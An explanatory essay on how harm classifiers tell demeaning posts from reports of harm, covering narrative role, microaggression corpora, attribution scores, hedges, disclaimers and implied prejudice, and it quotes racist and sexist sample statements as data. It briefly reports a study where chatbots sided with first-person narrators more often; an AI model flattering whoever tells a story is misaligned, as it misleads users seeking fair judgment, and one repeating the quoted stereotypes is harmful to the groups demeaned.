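The woman who told on video how a man had cut her off from her friends did not openly condemn him. A viewer can still make sense of her story, because she is the person it happened to. A writer's or speaker's part in the events is the narrative role: perpetrator, target, witness, or commentator, meaning someone who had no part in the events and only discusses them. The word "I" looks like an obvious sign of a target, but people in all four roles use it:

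- Perpetrator: "I told the new girl that valley people are thieves, and I've felt sick about it ever since."
- Target: "I'm from the valley, and my boss told me we're all thieves."
- Witness: "I was at the next desk when he told her that valley people are thieves."
- Commentator: "I read about that boss, and I think he should resign."

None of these posts is harmful, not even the perpetrator's, because he regrets what he said. If he ended with "and I'd say it again", his role would stay the same but the post would become harmful. So we can't choose the label from the writer's narrative role instead of their attitude. The role helps most when a post expresses no attitude, as in "She was called [slur]", which Yadav and Bhardwaj labelled misogynistic. If the writer is the woman's sister, the sentence is hard to read as an insult.

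To identify the writer's role, a filter first has to determine whether the writer took part in the events. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a test for this, which a language model applies to AI assistants' replies to detect those that play a character from the user's story. The only criterion is whether the speaker claims to have personally experienced the events. "I trusted you to take care of me" counts as such a claim, but harsh criticism of "you" doesn't. The test would separate the commentator above from the perpetrator and the target, but it wouldn't distinguish between those two, since both took part. A filter would still have to work out who did what to whom.

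*ExTax* (2026), a system for detecting disinformation, uses "narrative role" differently, to mean the part a text assigns to a character, such as "Overt Aggressors" or "Marginalized Sufferers", regardless of the character's actual moral standing. Those labels would be of little use for telling harmful statements from reports of harm, because people who demean a group often present themselves as its victims.

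### Acts and recalls

Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media*, trained encoders to separate harmful statements from targets' own accounts of harm. Racial microaggressions are subtle slights, often unintended, that rest on a stereotype. The researchers call a statement that commits one an act, as in "Why are black people so bad at swimming?", and a Black user's account of having been the target a recall. In one recall, a student writes that a teacher turned to her, the only Black child in the room, whenever race came up.

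Filters tend to pass harmful statements ("acts") because these contain no slurs, and to flag reports of harm ("recalls") because these are full of talk about racism. Black users call it "Facebook Jail" when Facebook locks them out of their accounts over posts about race.

To build the corpus, the researchers looked through about 150 Reddit forums. They checked 300 acts and 200 recalls by hand, then used phrases from these to search for more. They also added posts from a Tumblr site where people describe microaggressions. The corpus contains 2,000 acts and 1,264 recalls, all concerning Black people. They left out posts that mention race neutrally.

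Fifteen students, six of them Black, helped label the posts. They discussed 20 examples in a workshop and then took home about 300 posts each. Agreement on the acts was 0.77 (kappa), and the Black students' labels settled disagreements among the others. Gunturi and colleagues report that every post received at least three labels. But 15 students labeling about 300 posts each would produce only about 4,500 labels, and three labels for each of the 3,264 posts would require 9,792. Unless the researchers' own labels made up the difference, many posts must have had only one or two labels.

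The classification test used 2,100 posts, half acts and half recalls, with 1,680 for training and 420 for testing. It compared fine-tuned versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with three older kinds of classifier, which worked from counts of word sequences, counts weighted towards rarer words, or GloVe, a set of word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. The last column of the table follows from the precision and recall if the test set was evenly split between acts and recalls.

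| Model | Precision | Recall | Published accuracy | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, word sequences | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.716 | 0.750 |
| Logistic regression, GloVe | 0.719 | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.719 |
| BERT | 0.864 | 0.925 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| XLNet | 0.891 | 0.968 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| RoBERTa | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.954 | 0.934 |

The published figures are inconsistent. With 210 posts in each class, a recall of 0.950 means that RoBERTa missed about 10 posts in the target class, and a precision of 0.921 means that it wrongly included about 17 from the other class. That is roughly 28 errors in 420 posts, or 93.4% accuracy, whereas the published accuracy of 95.4% would mean 19 errors. The paper also gives the support vector machine's score as 0.760 in the text but 0.716 in the table. These inconsistencies don't change the main result, since the encoders beat the older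 models by more than 13 points on either set of figures. But they reduce RoBERTa's lead over XLNet from about 16 test posts to 4, which is far too few to call one better than the other.

(The 95.4% also appears in Gunturi (2023), a master's thesis with the same title. It describes the same corpus and isn't a second confirmation.)

### Dividing the credit among the words

To find out which words swayed RoBERTa, Gunturi and colleagues used integrated gradients, which shares out the credit for a decision among the words of the input. A gradient is a slope. It measures how fast the model's output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. The slope at the finished text can mislead, because a model that is already certain hardly reacts to small changes, even in the word that made it certain. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a blank input, moves in a straight line to the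 real one and averages the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here F is the model's output, for example the probability that a post is a recall. The real input is x, the blank input x′ consists of zeros, and α runs from 0 at the blank input to 1 at the real input.

Take an invented model with only two inputs, x₁ for "friend" and x₂ for "said". Each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it isn't, and

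$$F = 0.1 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_1x_2$$

The blank input gives a probability of 0.1, and a post with both words gives 0.9. Partway along the line, both inputs equal α.

1. The slope for "friend" is 0.5 + 0.3α. Its average between α = 0 and α = 1 is 0.65, so "friend" gets a score of 0.65.
2. The slope for "said" is 0.3α, which averages 0.15.
3. The scores add up to 0.80, exactly the rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

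In this model "said" has no effect by itself, because a post with "said" but no "friend" stays at 0.1. It still gets a score of 0.15 because the method splits the joint effect of the two words equally between them. The score therefore doesn't show whether a word matters alone or only in combination. This is a problem for studying narrative role, because "My friend told me I'm pretty for a black girl" and "I told my friend she's pretty for a black girl" use almost the same words but put the narrator in opposite roles, and only the way the words combine distinguishes them.

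RoBERTa represents each word as a vector with hundreds of entries, and the word's score is the sum over all of them. In this selection, positive scores count towards "recall" and negative scores towards "act".

| Word | Score | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| friend | 0.182 | 76 |
| job | 0.175 | 5 |
| manager | 0.167 | 31 |
| office | 0.151 | 75 |
| hair | 0.084 | 143 |
| loud | −0.018 | 11 |
| IQ | −0.048 | 7 |
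| question | −0.077 | 29 |
| why | −0.169 | 218 |

The words associated with recalls name people and places from daily life. A friend in these accounts is sometimes the person who made the remark and sometimes another target who was present. "Salon", "church", "grocery" and "gym" appear further down the list. Chiril and colleagues found much the same in French tweets, where a shared tag for public places improved BERT more than anything else they added. The words associated with acts are used either to ask questions or to talk about Black people as a type, like "population" and "primates".

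A few entries look unreliable. "Ignorance" has a score of −1.300, nearly eight times that of "why", based on only five occurrences. "California" has one of the highest scores for recalls but occurs only once.

The list also misses much of the corpus, since only 490 of the 2,000 acts and 626 of the 1,264 recalls contain any of the 40 leading words for their class. RoBERTa was right more than nine times in ten, so it must have recognised most of the acts by something else, possibly grammar. Gunturi and colleagues warn that the method relies on stripping common words and verb endings from the text, so the list may be missing "me" and "was", which would be evidence of a narrator telling what happened to her.

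### Tense and the first person

The researchers read random samples of 100 posts at a time. Posts that reported harm were mostly in the past tense and described a particular occasion, as in "I was at work when the topic of racism came up". Harmful posts tended to be about Black people in general, and used words like "all", "never" and "usually" or cited a crime statistic. The researchers give no counts for tense, so it is hard to say how strong the contrast is.

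Writers of acts used the first person to defend themselves in advance ("I'm not a racist, but"), while writers of recalls often used it to describe themselves, as in "I am a 22 year old, brown skinned African American girl". About 40% of the recalls that used the first person did so for self-description. The share is probably lower among recalls in general, because the researchers had searched for posts containing phrases such as "I'm a black woman" and "I'm a black guy".

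Neither clue is reliable. One recall, mostly in the present tense, complains of white people "singling me out at social events" in general and describes no particular occasion. One of the acts is a first-person story about the past, by someone who has "gotten robbed twice by a black person" and nearly was a third time that day. Gunturi and colleagues count this post among the acts that use anecdotes to stereotype Black people as criminals. A narrative role belongs to a particular event, so the writer can be the target of two robberies and still commit a harm by telling the story. A filter that learned to pass any post whose writer describes being a victim would pass this one.

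### Other ways to reach 95%

Gunturi and colleagues collected the two classes in different ways, so RoBERTa's score alone does not establish that the model had learned to recognise who did what to whom.

The search for acts used phrases such as "black people" and "African American men". The search for recalls used "microaggressions" and phrases in which narrators identify themselves as Black, such as "As a black woman" and "I'm a black student". The search for acts can also return recalls, since "As a black woman" contains "black woman". People checked the results, but "As a black woman" must still be far more common in the recalls than in the acts, and a model could treat it as a label for recalls.

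Acts and recalls also came mostly from different forums. Twenty-nine forums supplied only acts, among them Jokes, darkjokes and unpopularOpinion. Six supplied only recalls, including Blackladies, Mixedrace and interracialdating. Four supplied both. A model that could tell a joke forum from a support forum by tone, length and subject would classify most of these posts correctly without identifying who had insulted whom. The researchers note that many of their acts were comments on recalls in BlackPeopleTwitter, so that forum contains recalls even though it is listed as a source of acts only.

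The older models' weak scores, however, are evidence that the search phrases did not reveal the label. If they had, a program that counts words should have done very well, but none got much above 75%. Suppose that a fraction s of the recalls contained a telltale phrase and no acts did. A classifier that looked only for such phrases would find all of those recalls and label every other post an act, for an accuracy of (1 + s)/2, which is already 75% at s = 0.5. So no phrase that the word counters could detect can have distinguished many more than half of the recalls from acts.

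That argument depends on what the models could detect. Gunturi and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring words with CountVectorizer, a tool from the software library scikit-learn. By default, the tool discards one-letter words, and it splits "I'm" into "I" and "m" and discards both. "I'm a black woman" then leaves only the pair "black woman", which also appears in acts. If the researchers kept the defaults, the word counters had no access to "I", while RoBERTa did.

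Pretraining also gave RoBERTa an advantage over the word counters, because it produced similar vectors for "gym", "salon" and "café". RoBERTa could therefore learn from 840 recalls that people who mention everyday places are usually telling a story. A word counter has to learn each place separately, and "salon" occurs once. This advantage could raise RoBERTa's score a lot even if the model didn't identify who insulted whom. The GloVe models also had related vectors for such words, but they presumably averaged them over the whole post, so a single mention of a place had little effect.

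The safest conclusion is that the encoders learned to separate two kinds of writing. They may or may not have relied partly on narrative role to do so.

### Matched data

In a fair test, the form of a post would not predict its label. These four invented posts are a small example.

| | Report of harm | Harmful statement |
|---|---|---|
| First-person story | I was in the office when my manager told me I'm well spoken for a black woman. | I was in the office when a black woman came for an interview, and she was so well spoken I nearly fell off my chair. |
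| General question | Why do managers keep telling black women like me that we're well spoken? | Why are so few black women well spoken? |

A model that relies on form would label both stories as recalls and both questions as acts, so it would get two of the four right. It would score zero under the contrast-set rule, which gives credit only if the model labels every text in the set correctly. A few hundred such sets would probably be enough to show whether a model relies on form, if they came from enough different writers that no one's habits became a clue.

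Researchers could run some checks without writing new posts. They could delete the search phrases from the test posts and measure how far accuracy falls. They could train a model on the forums that supplied only one class and test it on the four that supplied both. Or they could compare the recalls from BlackPeopleTwitter with the comments that answer them, which would change the writer's role but keep the forum and subject the same.

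None of this covers witnesses or perpetrators, who are mostly missing from the corpus. A search for "As a black woman" won't find posts by the white colleague who overheard the remark, or by the manager who made it and later understood what he had said. If the manager writes "I told a candidate she was well spoken for a black woman, and I cringe whenever I think of it", he is both repeating the slight and admitting that he made it. A model that can label posts only as acts or recalls has to choose one.

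One could produce many such posts by keeping the events and changing the teller. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does something close to this with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrites each post in the third person, calling the writer "Person A", under instructions to keep every material fact and add none. A similar instruction could turn the scene in the office into three posts, told by the woman, the manager and the colleague. People would still have to label each version, because a manager who tells the story without regret is arguably repeating the slight.

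Some evidence suggests that generative models judge a story differently depending on who tells it. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models interpreted ambiguous social situations. They sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 responses when the story was in the first person and in 7 of 36 when a comparable story was in the third person. With so few responses, the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a manager who describes the interview himself would be judged less harshly than one described by someone else.

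### Testimony on a neighbourhood platform

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) tested five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including the newest large language models of the time, on real posts from a social network for neighbours. All five disproportionately flagged posts as toxic when the writers described being targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts.

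"Disproportionately" here means more often than accounts of other bad experiences. *Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a dissertation on the same research, compares accounts of racial discrimination with negative accounts unrelated to race. An invented pair would be "A man shouted at me that black people have no business on his street" and "A man shouted at me for parking on his street". Both writers are targets writing in the first person, so the way they tell the story can't explain why a filter treats their posts differently. But the first post names a group and repeats a demeaning claim, and a filter that reacts to those words will flag it more often.

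The posts compared here have the same form but different subjects, which is nearly the reverse of the problem with acts and recalls. Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the filters are unfair to people who report racism. It is weaker evidence that the filters failed to recognise these people as targets, because a filter could recognise a target and flag her post anyway.

Anyone who reads that a man shouted at the writer understands who did the shouting, so neighbours who flag the post presumably have another reason, such as discomfort with the subject or a belief that it doesn't belong on a site about lost cats and broken street lamps. Even a filter that perfectly distinguished people reporting harm from people doing it wouldn't stop these neighbours from flagging the post. Worse, a company that trained its filter on users' flags would be training it to flag the posts they object to.

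Lee and colleagues therefore reframed the platform's guidelines to change how people treat such posts. They found that people across the political spectrum then silenced fewer of them, which suggests that users had flagged some posts because of how they understood the rules. In another experiment, Black Americans who saw such a post suppressed came to think worse of the community and of their own place in it, so a false positive here also harms people who only witness it.

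### Labelling the roles themselves

In *I'm so sick and tired of this*, Yang, Tagore and Welles (2025) labeled narrative roles directly, by hand, in 874 posts from the Reddit forum r/racism. They sorted the posts into nine categories according to how close the narrator was to the perpetrator and to the victim. In many posts the narrator was only a bystander, sometimes to the mistreatment of a stranger. In many others the racism came from within the narrator's circle.

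These bystanders' posts would be a useful test for any filter trained on targets' accounts. A stranger on the train might write "he told her to go back where she came from." This post reports harm, but it has no "me" and doesn't begin with "As a black woman." Yang and colleagues also found that narrators' emotions and dilemmas differed between the categories, so a filter can't rely on a single tone either.

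Bullying is also hard to classify because one person can have several roles. *Attention* (2026) describes a simulated social network for studying why young adults don't speak up against cyberbullying, in which language models play scripted characters. In one script, the victim is a student president who gets unkind comments, and the "informer" is a classmate who has noticed the pattern. In another, about hazing, the "bystander" went through similar hazing the year before. If this character wrote to the newcomer, "They did the same to me last year, stop whining," the writer would be a witness to the present hazing, a target of last year's, and, by saying "stop whining", a participant in the bullying. A classifier that gives each post one role would miss the other two.

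Generative models have made it easy to label roles, since a researcher can ask for them directly. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a study of online advice about stalking and harassment through technology, has a model label the writer of each forum post as an abuser, a victim or neither, with no separate label for witnesses. The abuser label covers anyone who asks how to stalk, harass or manipulate a person, or who confesses to having done so. A man who wants to track his ex-wife's phone therefore gets the same label as one who is ashamed of having tracked it, although only the first is a danger to anyone who might answer him.

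The definitions classify a message by what the writer wants, which guards against harmful requests written in the voice of a victim. One example is "My ex has turned everyone against me and won't tell me where she lives, how do I find her address?" A model that relied on the voice would probably treat this as a victim's account, but the writer is asking for help finding someone who is hiding.

A writer who expresses guilt is not necessarily the perpetrator. *Stigma and Support in Online Sexual Violence Narratives on Reddit* (2026) used a language model to identify common themes in posts about sexual violence. In the posts that involved stigma, these included self-blame, playing down what had happened and fear of telling anyone. On its own, "It was my fault, I should never have gone back" could come from a target or a perpetrator. Other disclosures are hard to recognise as disclosures. One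 line from a post about harassment at work reads "there is no hr, no one higher than him". It contains no word for harassment and no "I", and a reader needs the rest of the post to know what he did.

Because real disclosures are private and painful to label, some researchers generate artificial ones. *ConVAWG* (2026) is a system that writes dialogues about violence against women and girls. It assigns the roles of perpetrator, victim and any third party before writing each dialogue, so every message already has a correct role label. But the system also gives each role its own style. As a dialogue escalates, the perpetrator moves from building rapport to manipulation and threats, while the victim becomes anxious, defensive or distressed. A classifier trained on these dialogues could score well by treating distress as the mark of a victim. It might then miss a victim who lists dates and times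 in a flat tone because she is writing for a lawyer, and label a perpetrator as a victim because he writes in tears that she has ruined his life.

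## Hedges and disclaimers

People who report harm often sound unsure and use hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "maybe" or "it seems". People who demean others often begin with a disclaimer, which denies a bad motive in advance, such as "I'm not a racist, but". The hedge in "Valley people are probably thieves" weakens the claim, while the disclaimer in "I have nothing against valley people, but they're thieves" leaves it at full strength and is meant to stop the reader from thinking badly of the writer.

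The University of Oxford's *Hedging*, a guide for students, divides hedges into approximators, such as "usually", which make a claim less precise, and shields, such as "I think", which make the writer less committed to it. A stereotype is still a stereotype with either kind of hedge. One harmful post in Gunturi and colleagues' corpus of racial slights says that Black people "usually" name their children after things they can't afford. The hedge makes this claim harder to refute, because a single counterexample no longer disproves it.

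Hedges can protect the speaker too, so the two categories overlap. *We Might Be Wrong* (2019) examines the suggestion that people who make unlikely claims can protect their reputations by hedging about their evidence. HateCheck includes threats worded as opinions about what should happen, because an interviewee told Röttger and colleagues that people use this wording to avoid legal consequences. "Somebody should burn their house down" doesn't commit the writer to doing anything, but it could frighten the family as much as a direct threat.

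### Apparent denials

The sociologists John Hewitt and Randall Stokes gave the standard account of disclaimers in 1975. Abdi's *Smoothing the rough edges* summarises their definition of disclaimers as devices to ward off the doubts and "negative typifications" that a speaker's intended conduct may bring. For example, a speaker who expects listeners to think him a racist for what he is about to say about Black people denies being one before he says it.

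Discourse analysts call "I have nothing against them, but" an apparent denial when the rest of the sentence expresses the prejudice the speaker has just denied. They argue that because most people disapprove of open prejudice, a speaker who wants to express it has to look unprejudiced. Van Dijk (1992), in *Discourse and the denial of racism*, studied such denials in everyday conversations, press reports and parliamentary debates. Bonilla-Silva, in *The Linguistics of Color Blind Racism*, likewise describes "semantic moves" that let white Americans express racial views safely.

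On this account, a disclaimer is evidence that the speaker foresaw offence, but not necessarily that the speaker is prejudiced, since people also foresee being misunderstood. According to a complaint on the blog Overcoming Bias, listeners routinely infer too much, for example that anyone who dislikes a proposed solution doesn't care about the problem. Most speakers don't mean to imply such things, so they have to keep adding disclaimers, and once most of them do, leaving one out starts to look suspicious.

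### Four sentences

| | Sentence | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer before a stereotype | I'm not a racist, but it seems that black people always talk through films. | Yes |
| Sincere denial | I have nothing against immigrants, but this bill is too badly drafted to help them. | No |
| Disclaimer quoted by a target | He said "I'm not a racist, but you people are always late", and everyone looked at me. | No, it reports harm |
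| Hedge inside testimony | Unfortunately, it's never going to change. Maybe I'm just being a pessimist, but... | No |

The first sentence shortens a post from Gunturi and colleagues' corpus. It has a disclaimer and a hedge, but neither makes it harmless. The disclaimer is about the writer's character and the stereotype is about Black people, so the post demeans Black people even if the writer is sincere about both. "It seems" makes the claim a little less firm, but the reader still learns what the writer thinks of Black people in cinemas. BERT's trouble with negation matters little here, because a model that handled "not" perfectly would detect only that the writer denies being a racist.

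The denial in the second sentence serves a legitimate purpose, because some readers would otherwise mistake the writer's criticism of the bill for hostility to immigrants. The clause after "but" is about the bill's drafting and is consistent with the denial.

The disclaimer in the third sentence belongs to the man being quoted. The target has good reason to include it, because it may have made his remark harder to answer at the time. A filter that treats the phrase as a warning sign has to attribute it to him, or it will count it as evidence that her report is harmful.

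The fourth comes from a Black writer's post about racism, which Gunturi and colleagues classify as a recall. The writer is tired of "begging" others to see Black people as human. "Maybe" weakens the prediction that nothing will change, but it doesn't cast doubt on the mistreatment. Gunturi and colleagues note that subtle slights often leave people wondering what the other person intended, so doubt of this kind is common among targets. A filter shouldn't treat it as a sign that the account is false or that the writer is preparing an insult.

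A simple check is to delete the hedge or disclaimer and see whether the answer changes. It doesn't in any of these four cases. But the check can fail, as in "Call me sexist, but I won't get in a car with my sister." The first four words turn a complaint about one bad driver into a remark about women.

### How readers take "I don't mean to be racist"

In Gunturi and colleagues' workshop for annotators, the Black participants treated phrases like "not to sound racist" and "I don't mean to be racist" as warnings that a slight might be near. One post asks why some Black people have large yellow eyes and adds, "I know this probably sounds really racist, but I don't mean to be one." They labelled it a harmful statement. One of them said that such a phrase "does not automatically absolve you of what you said before or after". (The paper credits nearly the same words to two different participants.)

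The participants who weren't Black often missed the warning. Gunturi and colleagues don't say how often, and they had too few students to measure precisely how the two groups differ in general. The difference still matters for anyone who trains a filter, because a model learns what its annotators noticed.

Sometimes the disclaimer is itself offensive. One writer says of characters in films and television, "I don't care if they are black, gay, green, alien, or inanimate objects", and later says he hated the film *Black Panther*. Several of the non-Black participants took the line about aliens to mean that everyone is equal. Black participants objected that it dismisses what people have gone through because of their race. Workshop participants also agreed that the remark about *Black Panther* was a slight, though on its own it would be an ordinary opinion about a film. Without the disclaimer,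 most of the reason to object to the post would be gone.

### Tweets that begin "call me sexist, but"

For *Call me sexist, but* (2020), Samory, Sen and colleagues searched Twitter for the disclaimer in their title and collected 3,826 tweets from 2008 to 2019. In a pilot study, annotators tended to assume that whatever came after the phrase was sexist, so the researchers removed it. For example, annotators saw "please tell me why all women suck at driving" without the opening "Call me sexist, but".

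Five crowdworkers in the United States judged each tweet. They had passed a test on definitions that the researchers drew from psychologists' questionnaires about sexist attitudes. A tweet counted as sexist if at least three of the five found its content or phrasing sexist. The researchers had samples from three older Twitter datasets judged in the same way.

| Source | Tweets judged | Judged sexist |
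|---|---|---|
| "Call me sexist, but" | 1,280 | 773 (60%) |
| Earlier dataset of hostile sexism | 678 | 278 (41%) |
| Earlier dataset of "benevolent" sexism, such as praise for women as delicate | 678 | 183 (27%) |
| Earlier dataset of other tweets | 678 | 8 (1%) |

The disclaimer predicted sexism better than the labels of two datasets that earlier researchers had built to contain only sexist material, so the Black students' suspicion of such phrases looks reasonable. But a filter that removed every tweet with the phrase would have wrongly removed 507 of the 1,280. Samory and colleagues don't sort these by type, but some were presumably jokes at the writer's own expense, like "call me sexist, but I think my wife should get the bigger pay rise".

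Hiding the phrase was right if it only prejudices readers, and in that case 60% is the fairer figure. If the phrase helps show what the writer meant, as in the remark about the sister's driving, annotators who couldn't see it lacked evidence, and the true share is higher. Samory and colleagues took the first view, and the Black participants in the other study held a view closer to the second. Neither study settles which is right. The labels also had no separate category for reports of sexism, and Samory and colleagues acknowledge that people on Twitter may express opinions they don't hold when they quote, joke or use sarcasm.

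### Editing the sexism out

Next, Samory and colleagues paid crowdworkers to change sexist messages as little as possible so that they were no longer sexist but still made sense. In their example, "women are usually not as smart as men" becomes "women are usually as smart as men" in one edit and "women are usually not as tall as men" in another. The workers produced 1,134 edits of 765 of the "call me sexist" tweets, and about the same number of edits for the other sources. Other annotators checked the edits, and the researchers threw out the 2.3% that still seemed sexist.

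These pairs are useful for training because most of the words in a sexist message now also appear in a harmless one. The word "usually" is in all three versions above, so it can't help a model tell them apart. In the altered training sets, edited messages replaced half of the non-sexist examples, and the total size stayed the same.

The table shows how this affected BERT. The first row comes from Samory and colleagues. The next two come from Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* The last two come from Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Both later papers used the same collection of edits.

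| Test | Measure | Trained without edits | Trained with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements from psychologists' questionnaires | Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Held-out texts from the same collection | Macro-F1 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tweets from the EXIST competition | Macro-F1 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| EXIST tweets with gender words | False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| EXIST tweets with gender words | False negative rate | 0.64 | 0.33 |

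The gain on the questionnaire statements is small, and the mixed training data included some of them. The gain on EXIST is much larger, while BERT's score on held-out texts from the original collection fell by only three points. BERT had evidently been relying on patterns in that collection that don't hold elsewhere.

The last two rows show that BERT missed about half as much sexism as before but flagged more than twice as many harmless tweets. The workers' choice of edits probably explains this. Sen and colleagues used word lists to sort the edits and found that 79% changed a gender word, 10% a negation and 1% a hedge. One worker turned "Females should not commentate on sport" into "AI should not commentate on sport". From many such pairs, a model learns that a message is sexist when it is about women but not when it is about something else.

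Sen and colleagues warn that these errors could affect people who report or protest against abuse. The EXIST rows can't show whether this happened, because EXIST's yes-or-no labels class reports of sexism as sexist. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from flagging such reports. HateCheck classes denunciations as harmless, and on its sentences about women, the false positive rate rose from 0.32 to 0.49. About 23 more of the 136 harmless sentences were therefore flagged, though Sen and colleagues don't say how many of them were denunciations.

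The edits can't have taught BERT much about hedges, since hardly any pair differs by a hedge. Nor could they teach it what a disclaimer does, because the annotators worked on tweets that no longer contained the disclaimer. Someone would have to write new pairs that differ only in a disclaimer, or in who says it. This now takes less work, as language models can help. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, found that edits by ChatGPT were nearly as useful for training as human ones. Two smaller programs often left the sexism in, so their "harmless" examples had the wrong label. For example, one changed "I do not like female engineering teachers" to "I do not like female managers teachers".

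### Finding a hedge and knowing its effect

BERT can find hedges very well in some kinds of text. The main test comes from CoNLL-2010, a competition in which programs looked for hedges in biomedical articles and Wikipedia. Annotators marked the phrases that expressed uncertainty, which are called cues. In *Resolving the Scope of Speculation and Negation using Transformer-Based Architectures*, Britto and Khandelwal (2020) fine-tuned BERT to mark cues in BioScope, the source of the competition's biomedical texts. They used their own split of the data instead of the competition's test. BERT's F1 was 93.05 on article abstracts, but the same model scored 27.91 on product reviews, where people use different words to hedge. After training on both kinds of text, it scored 92.40 on abstracts and 90.17 on reviews.

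Wikipedia is harder, because annotators also marked vague attributions such as "some people claim". In *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024), RoBERTa got an F1 of only 60.26 on the development sentences, while small recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, scored up to 65. The best of these networks reached 70.24 on the final test. Katerenchuk and Levitan suspect that 9,999 training sentences were too few for the larger models. The labels may also be part of the problem. According to *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates* (2012), the marked cues in the Wikipedia data include "people of the jewish tradition". The annotators marked this phrase because it is vague about who these people are. A harm filter trained on this data to recognise uncertainty might learn to associate uncertainty with the name of a group.

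Under the competition's rule, a single cue makes a whole sentence "uncertain". "My manager, who may have been drunk, told me that black women are lazy" therefore counts as uncertain, although the writer is quite sure of what the manager said. A better method also finds the hedge's scope, the words it applies to. In Britto and Khandelwal's example, "It might rain tomorrow", the cue is "might" and its scope is "rain tomorrow". They put a special token before the cue and trained BERT to label every word as inside or outside the scope. BERT's F1 on the abstracts was 96.88.

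Correctly identifying a hedge's scope doesn't determine whether the statement is harmful. Gunturi and colleagues' corpus contains both "Maybe I'm just being a pessimist" and "Maybe we shouldn't let them (Black people) vote". In each, the cue is "maybe" and the scope is the rest of the sentence, but the first writer is doubting their own pessimism and the second is suggesting that a group lose its right to vote. A filter that treats hedges as a sign of harmlessness becomes more likely to pass the second post, while one that treats them as a sign of evasion becomes more likely to flag the first. To classify both correctly, a filter needs information about what the writer is suggesting and whom it affects, which cue and scope labels don't provide.

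### Recent models

Researchers who study generative models still mostly count or extract hedges. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts them in models' explanations with a list of words like "maybe", "might" and "seem", ignoring any match with a negation in the three words before it. The list would find one hedge in the complaint about the cinema and one in the post by the self-described pessimist. It also counts hedges inside quotations. This matters little in the texts it was made for, which rarely quote anyone, but in a target's post it would count the hedges of the man she quotes as her own.

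*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead uses a language model to extract the hedges. Its prompt limits the output to phrases that would fit into a new sentence on any topic and excludes the original sentence's content. This suits a study of how confident models sound, but moderation needs the excluded content, since both posts that begin with "maybe" would be reduced to that word.

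Neither study tests how a model judges a post with a disclaimer, and very few direct tests seem to exist, even from 2025 and 2026. It is therefore unknown whether current models react to "I'm not a racist, but" as the Black participants did, or treat it as an excuse. A reasonable first test would give a model each of Samory and colleagues' 1,280 labelled tweets with and without "call me sexist, but" and compare its decisions. If the phrase made the model flag many more of the 507 harmless tweets, the model would be treating the phrase as a sign of sexism, as the crowdworkers in the pilot did. The disclaimer would be having the effect its users hope for if the model passed more of the 773 sexist tweets. A third version, beginning "My boss said, 'call me sexist, but'", would test whether the model flags the target's post because of her boss's disclaimer.

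## Harm that is implied

Implicit harm is a demeaning meaning that a reader must infer because no single word states it. One example from Gunturi and colleagues' corpus is the question "Do Black people even tan?", which their Black annotators took as a slight even though it contains no slur or insult. It also lacks a disclaimer such as "I'm not a racist, but", which can put a reader on guard.

Filters tend to miss implicitly harmful statements, which contain no word like "vermin" to flag. A target's report of such a statement is also harder to understand. A moderator who reads "she asked me whether I even tan" may miss the insult and wonder what the writer is complaining about.

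### Forms of implicit harm

The examples in this table come from Gunturi and colleagues' corpus, from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) and from *Finding Microaggressions in the Wild* (Breitfeller, Ahn and colleagues, 2019).

| Form | Example | What a reader infers |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposing question | Why do Black people like watermelon? | They all do, as in an old racist caricature |
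| Positive stereotype | They must be naturally athletic. | They didn't have to work for their success |
| Selective statistic | 90% of violent outbreaks were caused by Black people | Black people are dangerous |
| Comparison | For a female, you've got backbone. | Women usually lack courage |
| Irony | Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans | Disney hires only foreigners, or only people who aren't white |
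| Coded term | (((they))) | Jews |

The watermelon question presupposes its content, much as "Does my boss know that valley people are thieves?" presupposes that valley people are thieves. Anyone who answers "because it tastes good" has accepted the premise. "Do Black people even tan?" has no such premise, and its harm comes from the word "even" and from the decision to ask at all.

Even a correct statistic can demean people. One of the Black annotators pointed out that if the police set out to monitor minorities, they will almost inevitably produce a figure like the one in the table. The post doesn't mention this. ElSherief and colleagues note that coded language lets extremist groups deny what they meant, and it also gets past keyword filters.

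### One inference, step by step

Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, give the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women". Most listeners, they write, will infer that women candidates are less qualified. The sentence doesn't say so, but a listener could get there like this:

| Step | Outside knowledge it needs |
|---|---|
| Someone wants to hire more women, and the speaker expects this to mean lower standards. | People mostly argue against things that somebody has suggested. |
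| With lower standards, the employer would take people it now rejects, many of them women. | Employers turn down applicants who fall below some standard. |
| The speaker thinks that few women get hired because few are good enough. | There are other possible reasons, such as biased interviewers, but lower standards would be an odd remedy for those. |
| The speaker thinks that women in general are worse at this work. | There is a common stereotype to that effect. |

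If we replace "women" with "left-handed people", the first three steps still work, but the last one fails because there is no well-known stereotype about left-handed workers, so the sentence becomes merely puzzling.

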